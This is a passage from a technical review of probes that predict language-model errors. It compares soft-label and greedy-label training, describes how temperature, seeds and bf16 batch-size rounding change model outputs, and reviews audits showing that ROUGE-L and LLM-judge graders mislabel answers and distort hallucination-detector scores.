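| Gemma-4-E2B | 73.23 → 78.00 | 70.22 → 71.56 | 63.29 → 63.29 |

Soft labels did better in thirteen of the fifteen cases and tied in two. The average gain was 2.7 points, and the largest was 8.1, for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA. With about 1,000 test questions, an AUROC near 77 has a 95% interval of at least ±3 points. Part of that error cancels when two probes are scored on the same questions, but many of the individual gains could still be due to chance. Thirteen gains and no losses are much harder to explain by chance, even though the cases share models and questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also ranked the methods within each case and found the soft-trained probe's advantage statistically significant.

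The two ties are odd, because probes trained on different labels would rarely match to four digits on 1,500 test questions. On HotpotQA, the probes that read the model's answer also tied for three of the five models. A copying error, or accidentally training both probes on the same labels, seems at least as likely as a true lack of benefit.

The choice of probe mattered more than the choice of label. With greedy labels, the attention probe beat a linear probe on averaged last-layer states by a mean of 8.6 points. Miftakhova and Zaytsev didn't train the linear probe on soft labels, so the gain from soft labels may not carry over to the simpler probes used in most other studies.

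### Which label the test used

Both probes were probably tested on labels from the greedy answer, although Miftakhova and Zaytsev never say so outright. The scores are for "binary error classification", and the only binary target they define comes from the greedy answer. The same table includes an entropy score computed on the greedy answer, which would make little sense to evaluate against any other label.

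If the soft-trained probes were tested on hard labels, the result is stronger than it looks, because they outperformed the hard-trained probes on the type of label the hard-trained probes were trained to predict. But in that case the experiment doesn't show how well either type of probe predicts behavior at temperature 1. If the soft-trained probes were instead tested on thresholded soft labels, the two numbers in each cell would come from different tests, and the difference in test labels alone could explain the gain.

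AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is where soft labels should in theory have the clearest advantage and where the classifiers differed on CIFAR-10H-Hard. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe their task as estimating risk, but they report no Brier score or other measure of calibration.

### How large a gain to expect

Switching from greedy to soft labels changes the target and adds sampling noise, which greedy labels don't have. If soft labels still give better results in this comparison, it must be because they carry more information about the prompt or make training easier.

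By a rough calculation, switching from greedy labels to ten-sample labels should help a probe that picks up only a weak signal about as much as adding 11% more prompts. Suppose p, here the chance of a wrong answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the greedy answer is wrong exactly when p exceeds 0.5. The squared correlation r² between label and p is then 3/4 for a greedy label, compared with the earlier reliability figures of 1/3 for one sampled response and 5/6 for the mean of ten. For such a probe, M prompts with a given type of label are worth roughly r²M prompts labeled with p itself, so the 11% comes from the ratio of 5/6 to 3/4.

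Having 11% more data probably contributed little to the average gain of 2.7 points, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes did as well with 2,560 questions as with 48,540. Attention probes may need more data than theirs, but something else probably contributed to the gain too.

One possibility is that the greedy answer often differs from what the model usually says, as in the toy question about North America. Greedy labels would then carry less information than the calculation assumes. The share of prompts where the greedy label disagrees with most of the ten samples would show how common this is. Miftakhova and Zaytsev had the data to compute this share but don't report it.

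Soft labels may also make the attention probe easier to train. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* finds that validation loss starts to rise earlier with hard labels, a sign of overfitting. An attention probe can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, because q and the regression weights interact. If q is 0, every token gets the same weight and the probe becomes a linear probe on averaged states, so a well-trained attention probe should rarely do much worse than the linear one on the same layer. Yet for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, the greedy-trained attention probe scored 54.41 and the linear probe 56.91. The gain from soft labels was largest here, at 8.1 points, and some of it may reflect a poorly trained baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, question length alone scored 59.53, better than either attention probe.

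Probes that read the answer receive input about one particular answer, so a label averaged over ten other answers should suit them less well. Soft labels still raised their AUROC by about 1 point on average, with nearly three-quarters of the total gain coming from Qwen2.5-3B. Easier training seems to be part of the explanation, at least for that model. Repeating the training with several random seeds would test this, but the paper gives only one score per case.

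### The drop on MMLU-Pro

The result reversed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention probe's AUROC was 74.40 with greedy labels and 56.95 with soft labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, soft labels raised it from 50.00 to 53.55. However, an AUROC of exactly 50.00 suggests that the greedy-trained probe gave every question the same output, which leaves only the Qwen2.5-7B comparison usable.

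Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that soft labels don't help when the answer is a single token. More generally, they say the advantage shrinks as answers become more deterministic. A shrinking advantage could explain a gain of zero, but not a loss of 17 points. If the model always gave the same answer, the soft and greedy labels would be identical, and so would the scores.

Three other explanations are possible, and they tested none of them:

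- The soft label may rank questions differently from the greedy label. An option with a 30% chance is the greedy choice if the other nine have about 8% each, while an option with a 40% chance loses to a rival with 60%. But an option above 50% always wins and one below 10% never does, so the two rankings can't be very far apart unless most questions fall in between.
- The grader may have failed on sampled responses. If it checks whether the response contains the reference, and the reference is the letter "A", almost any full sentence could pass. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce more such sentences than greedy decoding.
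- Training may have failed. The linear probe scored 69.23 with greedy labels, so the hidden states do contain the information.

Scoring the soft labels as predictors of the greedy labels would narrow down the cause. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the soft labels are fine and the training went wrong. A much lower AUROC would suggest a problem with the sampling or the grader.

### Three, five and ten samples

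Miftakhova and Zaytsev also varied the number of samples behind each soft label, using two models on HotpotQA:

| Samples per prompt | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.47 | 52.47 |
| 5 | 58.17 | 53.82 |
| 10 | 59.07 | 58.26 |
| 10, main experiment | 65.48 | 58.79 |
| Greedy, main experiment | 60.13 | 58.10 |

Both models improved with more samples, as theory predicts. The 1.6-point gain for Llama-2-7B is within the margin of error, but the 5.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B probably is not. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came between five and ten samples, although the noise falls more slowly in that range than it does with fewer samples.

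For Llama-2-7B, the ablation's ten-sample score is 6.4 points below the main experiment's score for what should be the same setup. All three of the ablation's soft-label scores are also worse than the greedy baseline, but that comparison isn't valid because the two sets of runs must have differed in some way, perhaps in the layer or the data split.

The ablation starts at three samples per prompt, although the paper's theorem covers the one-sample case. It keeps the prompts fixed, so the ten-sample run uses more than three times as many responses as the three-sample run. The ablation therefore shows that extra samples per prompt can help, but not that they help more than the same number of responses to new prompts.

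### Six soft-label formulas

The ten answers can also be combined in other ways. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared six formulas, with these average scores across models:

| Soft label | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 79.45 | 74.13 |
| The same, weighted by answer probability | 77.77 | 74.02 |
| Relative probability of wrong and correct answers | 66.16 | 73.75 |
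| Greedy answer's distance in meaning from the reference | 62.03 | 55.93 |
| Average distance of the ten answers | 54.68 | 58.24 |
| Average distance, weighted by answer probability | 59.31 | 58.90 |

(The first row should match the main experiment, where the averages are 78.01 and 72.94. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The second formula counts probability twice, because likely answers already appear more often in the sample. For one-token answers, the label approaches the error probability at temperature 0.5 as the number of samples grows. In the toy question, the chance of a correct answer would fall from 0.60 to about 0.57. The weighting lowered scores by 1.7 points on SQuAD and 0.1 on Natural Questions, so a modest shift like this seems to do little harm.

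The third formula compares the average log-probability of wrong answers with that of correct ones. The number of each doesn't affect the result, so a prompt with one wrong answer in ten can get the same label as a prompt with nine.

The last three formulas replace the correct-or-wrong verdict with a distance between sentence embeddings. This works poorly when a wrong answer resembles the right one, as two city names might. The first and fifth formulas differ only in how they grade the same ten answers, but their scores are 25 points apart on SQuAD and 16 on Natural Questions. The gap between greedy and soft labels is much smaller. The comparison favors the share of wrong answers, because the test labels presumably come from the same grader and so share its mistakes.

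### One response against many in model routing

*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating sampling noise. The researchers trained routers that read only the text of a question and choose which of six models should answer it. For each of 200 training questions per dataset, they collected 25 responses from every model by sampling five responses to each of five rewordings at temperature 0.7. They then built 100 training sets, each with one randomly chosen response per question and model, and compared routers trained on these sets with routers trained on all 25 responses. They scored each router by the average quality of the chosen models' answers minus a small penalty for cost.

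Using all 25 responses gave a better score than using a single response in 40 of 42 comparisons across seven kinds of router, but the gains were small. Lai and colleagues report the spread across the 100 single-response training sets for 24 of these comparisons. In 14 of those 24, the gain was no larger than one standard deviation, so a lucky draw of single responses would often have done as well.

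The full method also changes the target by penalizing models whose quality varies. For one kind of router, Lai and colleagues separated the effect of this penalty from that of averaging. The average score was 0.612 with single responses, 0.626 with plain averages over all 25 responses, and 0.648 with the penalty added. Only the first gain, 0.014, comes from averaging. The further gain of 0.022 from the penalty is surprising, because the test score contains no such penalty and plain averages should be the right target for it. The penalty may be a useful correction when there are only 200 training questions, or the gain may be partly chance.

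Routing also has a problem that probes trained on p(x) avoid. Suppose a cheap model is right half the time and an expensive one 95% of the time. If each label names the winner after one response from each, with ties going to the cheap model, the cheap model wins 52.5% of the time, because it wins whenever it is right and also when both are wrong. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to choose the cheap model however many questions it saw. The errors don't average out because picking a winner is not a linear function of the grades. On the reading-comprehension set DROP-800, the winner based on one response per model differed from the winner based on all 25 in 47% of cases.

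Nine responses per question and model did almost as well as 25. Lai and colleagues did not try using more questions with fewer responses each. They could hardly have done so on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because their training and test sets together contained only 448 questions.

*Switchcraft* (2026) describes a router for AI agents that call software tools, and found no benefit from soft labels. The router, a small language model, chose a model that answered correctly 82.28% of the time when trained on soft labels from 20 runs per question, and 82.73% when trained on binary labels. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the soft-label test had only 1,224 questions and left out two large, mostly easy datasets.

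Any benefit from soft labels would probably be small here, since in theory they add little when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. For each model, only 10–22% of the success rates lay strictly between 0 and 1, and the overall average was 0.80. Even if 22% of questions had p = 0.5 and the rest had p = 0 or 1, a single run would have a reliability of about 0.66, compared with 0.97 for 20 runs. By the earlier calculation, using 20 runs per question would then help at most about as much as having 1.5 times as many questions with one run each.

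### Other uses of repeated samples

*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) trains language models to state their confidence along with an answer, using sampled answers to set the training targets. On SQuAD, AUROC was noticeably lower with few samples per question and leveled off as the number of samples increased. The experiments with two smaller models used 1,000 samples per question, far more than any of the probe studies.

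*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) finds a similar curve for questions about medical images and concludes that 10 to 20 samples are enough. This doesn't set a minimum for training labels, because the paper uses agreement among samples as the confidence score. Noise in the agreement therefore directly affects the result instead of averaging out over training prompts.

Hard labels sometimes work better than soft ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge single steps in a mathematical solution. They had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the right answer, and the hard label was 1 if any did. With 3 million training examples, the two kinds of label performed about equally. When the researchers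 kept only the 1.5 million examples where a language-model judge agreed with the labels about where the error was, hard labels did substantially better.

The likely reason is that the soft label estimates the wrong quantity. A step can be correct even when the rest of the problem is hard. If only 30% of completions from a correct step succeed, its soft label will be around 0.3, but its hard label will be 1 about 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also used squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard ones, so the difference in loss functions may have contributed.

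### The runs that are missing

For pre-generation probes, none of these studies separates the effect of changing the target from the effect of changing the noise. The simplest way to do this would be to add a third probe to Miftakhova and Zaytsev's experiment, trained on one temperature-1 response per prompt. It would have the same target as the ten-sample probe, so any consistent difference between the two would come from sampling noise. One of the ten existing samples could serve as the label, so no new responses would be needed.

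A fair test of cost would also give each method the same number of responses. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, so the 60,000 responses behind the 6,000 soft training labels could have covered 60,000 different questions. Under the same assumptions as before (evenly spread p, a weak signal and a greedy answer that follows the majority), the options compare as follows:

| Training labels | Responses | Rough worth in prompts labeled with p |
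|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 6,000 prompts | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| One sample, 6,000 prompts | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten samples, 6,000 prompts | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| One sample, 60,000 prompts | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Greedy, 60,000 prompts | 60,000 | 45,000 |

By this estimate, the best alternative to ten-sample labels is greedy labels on ten times as many prompts. This applies only to ranking prompts, not to calibration, and only if greedy answers usually match the majority answer. If one-sample labels did as well as greedy labels on the same 6,000 prompts, that assumption would be in doubt, and the gains would more likely come from the change of target.

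Each of these probes should be scored on both greedy labels and fresh samples at temperature 1. A probe trained for one decoding policy may also rank prompts well for the other, but testing on only one type of label can't show whether it does.

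## How behavior changes with temperature, seed and hardware

How well a probe transfers from one decoding policy to another depends on how much the model's behavior changes between them. Temperature can change behavior a lot. Even greedy decoding can produce different text when the same model runs with a different batch size or number format.

### One token at different temperatures

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and its three possible answers have probabilities of 0.40 (the correct one), 0.35 and 0.25 at temperature 1. To get the probabilities at another temperature T, we raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to 1, as before.

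| Temperature | Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 barely improves accuracy, while greedy decoding is always right. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would still be wrong about one time in five, because the top two answers have such similar probabilities. If the correct answer were the one with probability 0.35 at temperature 1, its probability would rise slightly at temperature 0.5 and fall to 0 under greedy decoding.

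### Why longer responses are different

This calculation doesn't apply to whole responses, because the model samples one token at a time and each token changes the probabilities of the next. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model starts a problem with method X 55% of the time and method Y 45% of the time. X leads to the correct answer 40% of the time and Y 90% of the time, so the model succeeds 62.5% of the time overall.

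At temperature 0.5, the model chooses X 60% of the time. X now succeeds 31% of the time and Y 99%, so the overall success rate falls to 58%. Greedy decoding always fails because it picks X and then the wrong answer, even though the most likely complete response at temperature 1 is Y followed by the correct answer. If temperature acted on complete responses instead of tokens, the success rate at 0.5 would rise to 66%.

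Lower temperatures can also help long responses by preventing rare mistakes. If each of 1,000 tokens were a choice between one good and one fatal option, with a 0.1% chance of the fatal one at temperature 1, only 37% of responses would avoid a fatal error. At temperature 0.5, 99.9% would. Real models can recover from many errors, and many token choices affect only the wording. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger for a given model and set of prompts.

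### The temperature at which an answer breaks

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, measured how temperature affects short factual answers. They tested five models on questions from three datasets, without providing any source text. For each model and dataset, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then sampled ten answers to each question, of at most five tokens, at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. A question's breaking temperature is the first at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct. The question in the table above would break at 0.4, where the correct answer has a probability of 0.49.

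Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and dataset. The two Llama models lost the most, in some cases over 60% of their accuracy. Fastowski and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Renze and Guven, which found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on accuracy.

Question selection may explain some of the difference. The sample included only questions that the model got right at temperature 0, so average accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. It left out questions that the model got wrong at temperature 0 but sometimes right at higher temperatures. Suppose every question in a dataset has the probabilities in the table, but the 0.40 answer is correct for half of them and the 0.35 answer is correct for the other half. Only the first half would be selected. Going from greedy decoding to temperature 1 lowers accuracy from 100% to 40%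 on that half, but only from 50% to 37.5% on the whole dataset.

Sampling noise also tends to make measured breaking temperatures too low. If a model's true success rate were 0.6 at five consecutive temperatures, there would be a 17% chance at each temperature that fewer than half of ten sampled answers were correct. The question would appear to break at one or more of the five temperatures about 60% of the time.

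Questions with the same greedy label can break at very different temperatures, which matters when choosing labels. The uncertainty of the original answer, measured by the entropy of its token probabilities, only roughly predicts the breaking temperature. The correlation was −0.48 on average for most of the models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Noise in the breaking temperatures would weaken this correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

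### Same prompt, different seed

A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so runs with different seeds at the same temperature give independent samples. The average score can be stable across seeds even when individual labels change. On 1,000 questions with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, overall accuracy would typically vary by 1.3 percentage points between seeds, but the grades from any two runs would differ on about a third of the questions.

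Whether a model answers a question correctly can vary little from sample to sample. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each gave six short answers, one greedy and five sampled at temperature 0.5, to about 23,000 to 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On 94.7% to 96.6% of the questions, all six answers were correct or all six were wrong. If p, the probability of a correct answer, were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, six samples would agree that completely only 29% of the time.

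These figures put an upper limit on the sampling noise. Even if every remaining question had three correct and three wrong answers, two randomly chosen answers to the same question would get different grades at most 3.2% of the time. By the earlier formulas, a single answer per question would have a reliability above 0.9, so more samples per question would improve these labels very little.

The low temperature is probably part of the reason. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 90% of the time at temperature 1, six sampled answers would all be correct 53% of the time at that temperature and 93% of the time at 0.5. Longer responses also give the model more chances to diverge, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning models.

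Rewording the prompt changed about as many answers as resampling, or more. Of the questions a model had answered correctly all six times, 3.7% to 13.9% got a wrong answer under different instructions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The new prompts also contained one example question instead of three, so the instructions may not be the only cause. A probe might predict such changes because rewording the prompt changes the hidden state, while a new seed does not.

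### Why greedy decoding can give different text

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. The number format bf16, which many models use, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

GPUs process several prompts in a batch, and the batch size can change how they split up and order these sums. A prompt's results can therefore depend on how many other prompts are in its batch. This matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In the table above, the answers with probabilities 0.40 and 0.35 have scores that differ by only 0.13. If these scores were between 16 and 32, bf16 could store them only in steps of 0.125, so a single rounding step could remove nearly all of the difference.

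Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats. Each model continued the same texts by 20 tokens with greedy decoding. The table compares the tokens from pairs of runs:

| Difference between the two runs | First token differs | 20th token differs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 (32-bit) | 0% | 0% |
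| Batch size, in fp16 (16-bit, finer rounding than bf16) | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Batch size, in bf16 (16-bit) | 2.1% | 25.1% |
| fp32 in one run, bf16 in the other | 2.6% | 31.7% |

A response that diverges early usually stays different because the model continues from different text. With bf16, about 26% of the continuations differed at one or more of the four positions Khatri checked. If responses kept diverging at the same rate, 99% would diverge within 300 tokens.

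Grades should change much less often than the text does, because different wording often leads to the same answer. Khatri didn't grade the continuations. The inputs were film reviews, text messages and questions without a chat template, so many continuations had no single natural next word. Ties between possible next words should be rarer when a question has one clear answer. For long reasoning, however, the changes can affect correctness. Khatri cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that batch size, number format, and the type and number of GPUs can change both the outputs and the accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

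Greedy labels therefore allow a perfect score only if the whole setup is fixed. Suppose greedy grades differ between two randomly chosen runs on 2% of prompts. The best possible Brier score is then 0.01, and the best possible accuracy is between 98% and 99%. These limits would rarely matter for a probe with an AUROC of 0.8, but they would matter for one that appears close to perfect. Researchers can measure the disagreement rate by repeating the greedy run with a different batch size and comparing grades prompt by prompt. Comparing only the average accuracy could miss changes that cancel out.

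In Khatri's tests, running the model in fp32 kept every checked token the same across batch sizes, but fp32 needs twice the memory of a 16-bit format. Another option is software Thinking Machines Lab released in 2025, which is designed to give the same result at any batch size. With Gemma-3-4B in fp16, some internal values exceeded the largest number the format can hold. This made all the output scores invalid, so any labels from such a run would be meaningless.

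### What happens to the probe's input

The same rounding differences alter the hidden state at the prompt's last token, but they have very little effect on a probe. In bf16, changing the batch size typically moved this state by about 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. Khatri trained 768 probes at the prompt's last token and at later tokens, then tested them on hidden states from other batch sizes and number formats. The accuracy of the probes at the prompt's last token never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. When pairs of runs were compared, 0.076% of individual predictions changed.

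Changing only the batch size in bf16 changed 2.1% of the model's first tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' predictions. Khatri explains that a probe usually has a clear margin between its two classes, while the model chooses among about 100,000 tokens and the top two are often nearly tied.

Probes that read generated text are more sensitive to numerical differences between runs than pre-generation probes. At the 20th generated token, 12.9% of predictions changed when the two runs had produced different text, but only 0.15% changed when the text matched at every checked position. Pre-generation probes avoid this problem because both runs start from the same prompt, but numerical differences can still affect their training labels, which depend on the generated text.

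Khatri's probes predicted whether a review was positive and whether a message was spam. These tasks are easier than predicting whether a model will answer correctly, so a behavior probe may have more prompts close to its cutoff and more predictions that flip. Its AUROC should still hardly change, because such small shifts in score can only swap the ranks of prompts with nearly equal scores.

### Temperature 1 or the deployment temperature

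The main argument for labeling at temperature 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. These probabilities carry information that greedy decoding discards, but they also reflect phrasing and lucky guesses, so Fastowski and colleagues' description of the distribution as the model's "true knowledge representation" overstates the case. Temperature 1 is also a reasonable default if users will choose their own settings, or if several studies need comparable labels.

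For a system with a fixed temperature, it is better to sample the labels at that temperature, because p(x) then describes what the system will do. Suppose a system uses greedy decoding and answers only when its probe predicts a success rate above 0.5. A perfect probe trained on temperature-1 labels would output 0.40 for the question in the first table, so the system would decline a question it always gets right.

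Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* and found that temperature can strongly affect how well entropy predicts errors, because the samples need to be both accurate and varied. If the temperature is too low, nearly all the samples agree and the entropy is close to 0 for most questions. Correctness labels don't need varied samples, so a temperature recommended for an entropy score isn't necessarily right for them.

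If the labeling and deployment temperatures differ, the damage depends on the possible answers. With only two, changing the temperature turns p into

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

The success rate at the new temperature always increases with p, the rate at the original temperature, so the prompts stay in the same order and only the probe's probabilities are wrong. For example, a success rate of 0.70 at temperature 1 becomes 0.84 at temperature 0.5. Recalibrating the probe on a small set of responses sampled at the deployment temperature would correct the probabilities.

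With more possible answers, temperature can change the order of prompts by difficulty. Suppose a second question has a correct answer with probability 0.45 and one wrong answer with probability 0.55. At temperature 1, this question is easier than the one in the first table (0.45 against 0.40). At temperature 0.5, the question in the first table is easier (0.46 against 0.40), and under greedy decoding the model always gets that one right and the second one wrong. Recalibration can't fix this, because it keeps the probe's ranking of the prompts.

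The probe studies give little evidence about how often behavior changes with temperature, seed or hardware. Lugoloobi and colleagues state that their probes remain stable across sampling temperatures, but their appendix lists only one temperature per model. Their comparison of greedy and majority-vote labels can't isolate the effect of temperature, because it also changes how responses are turned into a label. The temperature used for some of their labels is also unclear, since the main text gives a default of 1 for success rates while the appendix lists 0.7 for the Qwen2.5-Math models.

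Miftakhova and Zaytsev's experiment is probably the closest to a real mismatch. Their soft-label probes, which they appear to have tested on greedy answers, did at least as well as the greedy-trained ones outside multiple choice. A mismatch therefore doesn't always hurt the ranking, but the soft-label probes also had ten times as many responses to learn from. None of these studies trained the same probe on equal numbers of responses at two temperatures and tested it at both, so none measured how much a mismatch hurts performance.

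Researchers can check whether labels from one temperature hold at another without training any probes. They can sample several responses per prompt at both temperatures for a few hundred prompts, then correlate the two sets of soft labels. Sampling noise lowers this correlation, so they should divide it by the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities. For example, if the correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.83 and 0.90, the corrected value is 0.93. A corrected value close to 1 means that recalibration should be enough, and a much lower value means that the prompts need new labels.

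For short answers, weighting the existing responses can replace new sampling. If one-token answers were sampled at temperature 1, weighting each by its probability, as in one of Miftakhova and Zaytsev's formulas, estimates how often it would appear at temperature 0.5. For any other temperature T, the weight is the probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. In ten samples from the first table's question, the three answers would appear 4, 3.5 and 2.5 times on average. Weighting these counts by the answers' probabilities, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, gives the correct answer a 0.46 share of the total, which matches the table. For longer responses, the weights multiply across tokens and can differ by factors of millions, so a single response may determine the whole label. The only practical option is then to sample again at the deployment temperature.

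## Audits of graders that mark answers correct or wrong

Most probe studies don't measure how often their grader is wrong. Phillips and colleagues give no error rate for their language-model judge, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev say only that their automatic grading is occasionally incorrect. The best figures come from audits in which people mark a sample of the answers the grader marked. Error rates in these audits range from a few percent to more than three-quarters, depending on the grader and on how wordy the answers are.

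### String matching and word overlap

Exact match accepts a response only if it equals a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. An alias list adds other accepted names. Exact match typically errs by rejecting a correct answer because the model wrote it as a full sentence.

ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, tolerates some extra words. If the response has n words, the reference has r words and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, the usual version of the score is

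2L / (n + r).

A response counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and gave a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813", the reference answer. The sentence scores 2/13, or 0.15, so it fails at either threshold. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, no response longer than five words can pass. Wrong answers can pass if they have the same form as the reference. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

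The same study graded answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in two ways, with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge that saw the reference answer. Some prompts included five example questions with short answers. The last column below is the smallest share of judge-accepted answers that ROUGE-L must have rejected, given the two acceptance rates:

| Answers | ROUGE-L accepts | Judge accepts | Minimum rejected by ROUGE-L |
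|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% | 80% |
| Mistral, NQ-Open, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% | 42% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA, no examples | 29.0% | 64.8% | 55% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA, five examples | 53.8% | 69.7% | 23% |
| Llama, TriviaQA, no examples | 58.8% | 71.1% | 17% |
| Llama, TriviaQA, five examples | 63.7% | 69.4% | 8% |

NQ-Open is a version of Natural Questions without source passages. The examples help because they teach the model to give short answers. Exact match would do no better than ROUGE-L on any of these rows, because a response that exactly matches the reference has a ROUGE-L score of 1. Exact match therefore can't accept more answers than ROUGE-L does with the same references.

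Much of the problem comes from the threshold. Without one, ROUGE-L separated judge-accepted from judge-rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.825 for Mistral and 0.878 for Llama, averaged over three datasets and without examples in the prompt. BERTScore, which compares word embeddings and is meant to capture meaning, scored 0.730 and 0.769. There may be no threshold that works everywhere, since Santilli and colleagues found that the best one differs between datasets and depends heavily on how wordy the responses are. For example, a seven-word response that contains a two-word reference scores 0.44, so it counts as correct in a study with a threshold of 0.3 but wrong in one with a threshold of 0.5.

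Miftakhova and Zaytsev's grader first checks whether the response contains the reference, which avoids the penalty for length. It applies its ROUGE-L and entailment thresholds only to responses that fail this check, and few of those are then marked correct. "Robert Downey" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.8 against "Robert Downey Jr." and goes on to the entailment model, but a five-word response containing the same two words scores 0.5 and fails. If the reference is a single word and the response doesn't contain it, the response is always marked wrong, even if it uses a good synonym.

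Santilli and colleagues tested a closely related check, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the response in the right order. Of the graders they compared with human marks, only the language-model judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed with people better than this check did. A model can pass the check by listing several answers, one of which is right. This weakness matters for soft labels at temperature 1 if sampled responses ramble more than greedy ones.

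### Two hundred answers marked by people

*The Illusion of Progress* also had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The annotators agreed with each other well, with a kappa of 0.80. Against their consensus, the judge had a kappa of 0.72 and ROUGE-L 0.14. The study doesn't print the underlying counts, but its precision, recall and agreement figures all match these:

| Human verdict | Answers | Rejected by ROUGE-L | Rejected by the judge |
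|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Wrong | 70 | 67 | 67 |

On this sample, then, ROUGE-L had a false-reject rate of 77% and the judge 18%. Both had a false-accept rate of 4%. (One passage in the study describes ROUGE-L as missing many wrong answers, which is the opposite of what its own figures show.)

These rates don't apply to Mistral's answers in general, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, and these are harder to grade than most. The prompt for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have added to its errors. It opens with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible, apparently left over from the prompt for the answering model, and conveys the grading task only through four examples.

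Phillips and colleagues' results suggest that judges do better on ordinary answers. Their judge accepted 52.3% of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA. If it had made random errors at the rates in the table, the earlier formula would limit even a perfect probe to a measured AUROC of about 0.86, but their correctness probe scored 0.888. With only 150 test questions, the probe could have exceeded the limit by chance. More likely, their judge made fewer errors, or its errors were correlated with something the probe could detect.

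Santilli and colleagues' audit is more representative because they drew its questions at random. They took 150 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and four people marked each of Qwen2.5-7B's 450 answers. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family. They recommend checking a judge against human marks before using it on a new task, because accuracy can depend on the judging model, the prompt and the dataset.

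### How detector scores change with the grader

*The Illusion of Progress* then scored several hallucination detectors, which are methods for flagging wrong answers, against both kinds of label. For Mistral on NQ-Open without example questions, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (how widely the hidden states spread) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
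| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy goes from the worst of the four to the best. The study reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but this divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%.

Random grading errors can't explain these changes, because they would pull AUROC toward 0.5 and the less accurate grader would give lower scores. ROUGE-L is less accurate but gives much higher scores, so its errors must raise the detectors' scores. Answer length is the obvious link, since ROUGE-L rejects long answers and eRank's scores for Mistral correlate with length at 0.80. An experiment with repetition supports this: duplicating sentences in the answers, which adds no information, raised AUROC against ROUGE-L labels on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

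The effect was much weaker for Llama on TriviaQA, where the two graders' acceptance rates were closer. Semantic entropy scored 0.769 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.832 with judge labels, and perplexity also scored higher with judge labels. Random errors in the ROUGE-L labels would be expected to lower both scores.

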